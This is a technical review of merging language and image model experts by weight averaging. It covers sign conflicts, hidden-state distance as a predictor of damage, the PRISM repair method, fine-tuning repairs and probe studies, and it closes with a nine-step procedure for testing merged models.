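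Opposite signs can be useful. In *GLOBA*, Liu, Li and Zhou (2026) re-expressed task vectors in a shared set of directions and sorted the overlaps between experts into types. They then added one type at a time from a coding expert to a maths expert built on Llama 2 7B. Adding the overlaps with opposite signs cut GSM8K accuracy from 51.6% to zero. Adding those with the same sign cut it to 5.4% and also reduced coding performance to zero, so matching signs gave almost no protection.

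When Liu and colleagues instead merged the coding expert with an instruction-following expert, every type of overlap improved coding, including the opposite-sign type. Results were mixed when they merged maths and instruction experts. Deleting the opposite-sign part gave 52.2% on maths and a 30.3% win rate on instructions, while strengthening it by a fifth gave 50.0% and 39.1%. These signs refer to directions that mix many weights, so they aren't the signs that TIES compares. Even so, a rule that always deletes disagreement would have removed something useful for following instructions.

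### Comparing what the experts do

Cao and colleagues did find one measure that predicted losses, the distance between the experts' hidden states (their last-layer activations) on the same inputs, five from each task. Experts with more distant hidden states merged worse under four of the five rules (p between 0.001 and 0.006). The exception was DARE, which was unstable throughout.

This distance might matter because it limits how closely a merged model can match both experts. If the experts' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's must differ from at least one expert's by Δ/2 or more. Cao and colleagues build this into a theorem, but it assumes that every weighted average of the experts keeps a low loss. That assumption rules out the collapse the theorem is meant to explain, so the evidence that distance matters comes mainly from the experiments.

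They also use "collapse" differently, comparing a merge with each expert rather than with the base, so simple dilution can count as collapse. When they averaged eight experts, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 38.0% on a small pronoun-resolution task and from 84.2% to 62.6% on spotting duplicate questions. A model that always answered "not a duplicate" would get about 62.6% on the duplicate-question task. The merge may have lost the skill without suffering any general damage.

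The hidden-state measure is also sometimes wrong. Among eight public LoRA adapters, the one with by far the highest predicted difficulty did lose 76% of its score under averaging, but two that were predicted to be easy to merge lost 30% and 40%. A low distance is a good sign, but the merged model still needs to be tested.

For image classifiers, the measures that best predict accuracy after merging depend partly on the merging rule. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated 28 measures for each of 190 pairs of CLIP experts and used them to fit a linear predictor of accuracy after merging. On pairs that included a task the predictor had not seen, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the rule. The five most important measures for one rule overlapped with those for another by only 64% on average, and a measure that predicted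 higher accuracy under one rule could predict lower accuracy under another.

Agreement between the experts' gradients was the most consistent signal. This makes sense because similar gradients suggest that training on either task would move the weights in similar directions. Estimating the gradients takes ten examples per task and a backward pass through each model. Zhou and colleagues see their results as evidence against treating mergeability as a fixed property of one expert, which Rahamim and colleagues had proposed for LoRA adapters.

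### Why other studies found task arithmetic safe

The size of the updates may explain why the maths and coding merge collapsed while Hitit and colleagues' task-arithmetic merges of public checkpoints stayed close to the base model's accuracy or beat it. They measured the distance from the base to each merged model, which is the length of the combined update. This distance was generally below 50 for task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock. It was more than 300 for the larger models merged with Iso-C and TSV-Merge, the two rules that lost the most accuracy.

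The same distance for the maths and coding merge can be calculated from its interference score, the fraction of power that survives averaging (about 63%) and the number of MLP weights (about 5.7 billion). Even at half strength, the merge is roughly 590 from the base. This distance is more than ten times as large, although the models differ, so the two are not strictly comparable.

The experts had been trained very differently. Most public checkpoints are short fine-tunes, while Qwen's maths and coding models had long additional pretraining, which changes weights much more. Lee and colleagues also merged six assorted public Qwen experts, including the maths and coding models, and found no harm (68.0%, against 68.1% for the base). Shrinking the updates to the length of the shortest and then applying a sixth of their average left a score of only 0.000005.

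Experts in tone, length or faithfulness usually come from brief preference training, so a merge of two or three of them is unlikely to collapse in this way at ordinary coefficients. The merged model can still become less accurate or refuse less often, and the score does not predict either change. A single task vector has zero variance by definition, so the score would not have predicted the damage from the trait edit that reduced Llama's GSM8K accuracy almost to zero.

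### PRISM

Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, removes most of the merged update and keeps a few large entries. It works in five steps.

1. Shrink the task vectors to equal length and average them.
2. In each layer, take σ, the square root of the mean interference, and calculate the threshold t = σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of MLP weights in the layer.
3. Set every entry of the average smaller than t to zero, and move the rest towards zero by t. With a threshold of 0.15, the average (0.05, −0.10, 0.25, 0.20) becomes (0, 0, 0.10, 0.05).
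4. If fewer than 0.1% of a matrix's entries survive, lower the threshold until about 0.1% do.
5. Multiply the result by c and add it to the base.

PRISM skips the thresholding when cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference, on the grounds that the experts are then mostly changing different weights. Both collapses that the score missed fall below this limit, so PRISM returns the plain average for them and leaves both models broken.

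In a layer of this size, t is about six times σ, and almost no entries in the average are that large. For the maths and coding merge, only 0.01% of entries would survive, so the lower limit of 0.1% applies in every layer. Doubling or tripling the threshold in step 2 gives exactly the same weights. At its default settings, PRISM keeps the largest 0.1% of entries and shrinks them, and the measured interference affects the result only through the gate.

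PRISM prevents collapse. Its mean score across six tests, 67.8%, is statistically tied with the base model's 68.0%, and it kept all five flagged merges within half a point of their bases. But it hardly combines the experts' skills. It scored 30.2% on MATH, against 38.2% for the base and 53.6% for the maths expert, and was also below the base on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP. No merge at any coefficient tested, with or without PRISM, reached the base model's scores on MATH or HumanEval.

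PRISM's update is 2.2% as long as the plain average, so Lee and colleagues ran a control to test how much of its benefit comes from making a smaller change. They multiplied the whole average by 0.022, without selecting any entries. The resulting model averaged 68.1% and also did not collapse.

Selecting entries may still help. On the stricter coding tests, PRISM scored 65.9% on HumanEval, compared with 62.2% for the control and 62.8% for the base, and it beat both on the other three scores. But its HumanEval lead over the base is only five of 164 problems, and with the other HumanEval prompts it scored more than five points below the base, so the gain is weak evidence of transferred skill.

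PRISM also removes nearly all the gains from merges that already work. Averaging two Llama 3.1 experts raised the mean from 59.3% to 62.6%, and applying PRISM brought it back to 59.6%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend PRISM only above the score threshold. That recommendation may still be too broad for steering, because nobody has measured whether an expert's effect on tone or length survives when so little of its update remains. A developer whose merge collapses might do better to keep the experts separate.

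### Repair by further training

Another option is to drop the rule against training and fine-tune the merged model itself. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, did this with data held back from the experts' training, which most methods use only to tune coefficients. On nine image tasks with a small CLIP model, fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 9 to 20 points over the untuned merge, depending on the merging rule. It also beat the best coefficients they could find on both the image tasks and four language tasks. On the image tasks, one example per class was enough to do so.

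Changing the coefficients can't do the same, because it only moves the model within the space of weighted sums of task vectors. When Yang and colleagues split the fine-tuning update into a part inside that space and a part outside it, applying only the part inside changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

Some of the improvement comes from training on the tasks. On images, fine-tuning the pretrained model on the same data, without merging, beat averaging, TIES and DARE with tuned coefficients. Fine-tuning a merged model worked better still. For steering, the main drawback is that every new set of coefficients produces a new model to repair, and the repair needs examples with the desired attributes in the desired proportions.

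A halfway option is to choose a separate coefficient for each row of a weight matrix. A May 2026 note by Bethan Evans of Oxford Mathematics describes doing this by minimising the squared error of the merged model's outputs on calibration data. If the network is roughly linear in the updates, this minimisation has a single best solution that standard methods can find. Evans reports lower output error than task arithmetic, model soups and DARE, but a small output error doesn't guarantee good reasoning or the right tone.

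### When internal measures and benchmarks disagree

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, ran benchmarks on merged models and also examined their internals, which might seem a more direct way to find damage. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the maths model and with the coding model, using five merging rules. To examine the internals, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a linguistic property, such as a word's form or its role in the sentence, from the model's last layer.

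The merged models mostly scored between their parents on benchmarks. Some beat both parents on probes for word structure and syntax, including nearly all of the merges with the maths model. Across models, scores on these two kinds of probe correlated with benchmark results at only 0.14 to 0.33, and these were the strongest correlations in the study.

The two kinds of test measure different things. A probe shows that a newly trained classifier can extract some information from the activations, but the model's own output layer may not use that information. Averaging could preserve grammatical information from both parent models while disrupting the longer chain of computation needed to solve a problem. The tests also cover different abilities, and a model can represent grammar well but still be bad at algebra. Sigrist and Waldis tested only the last layer of one model family, so their results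 don't rule out better internal measures.

Their average included the coding model at half strength, but they merged whole models and saw no general collapse on the benchmarks. This fits the suspicion that leaving attention at its base values contributed to the collapse of the coding merges. However, most of their tests were multiple-choice, and the merged models did worse than their parents on hard maths, the one test that required written solutions.

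### A testing procedure

A developer needs a few quick checks before merging and a wider set of tests afterwards, because no single warning sign reveals every kind of damage.

1. Calculate the length of the planned update, the total power and the interference score, with the real coefficients and any rescaling included. Treat a score above 0.0019 as a strong warning, but don't treat a lower score as clearance, especially if the experts share a long history of further training.
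2. Run all the experts on a few dozen shared inputs and compare their hidden states. Song and Zheng recommend checking this before sign conflicts, which they keep as a secondary indicator. The evidence from Lee and colleagues suggests giving signs very little weight.
3. Sweep the coefficients from near zero to beyond the intended setting. Include each expert on its own at the same coefficients. If the base plus half of one task vector already fails, the problem isn't a conflict between experts.
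4. Measure each target attribute on held-out examples, with at least one test that played no part in training the expert. A merge that keeps every benchmark score may simply have lost the attribute.
5. Test abilities that the merge was not meant to change, such as general knowledge, maths, coding, following instructions, calibration and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues warn that their own tests did not cover safety.
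6. Include tasks that require written answers, and read a sample of the output. Record answer length, repetition and empty replies. Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick first check, since severe collapses raise it enormously.
7. Test the attributes together on the same prompts. A merge for plain, correct explanations should produce answers that are both plain and correct, and separate averages can hide a model that achieves only one at a time.
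8. Compare the result with the base model, every expert and a prompted version of the base. Add a control that moves the same distance along one expert's task vector, and after a repair, one that shrinks the whole merge to the repaired length.
9. Choose the coefficients on one set of examples and report the final scores on another. If no setting beats the base on the target attribute without unacceptable losses elsewhere, don't use the merge.
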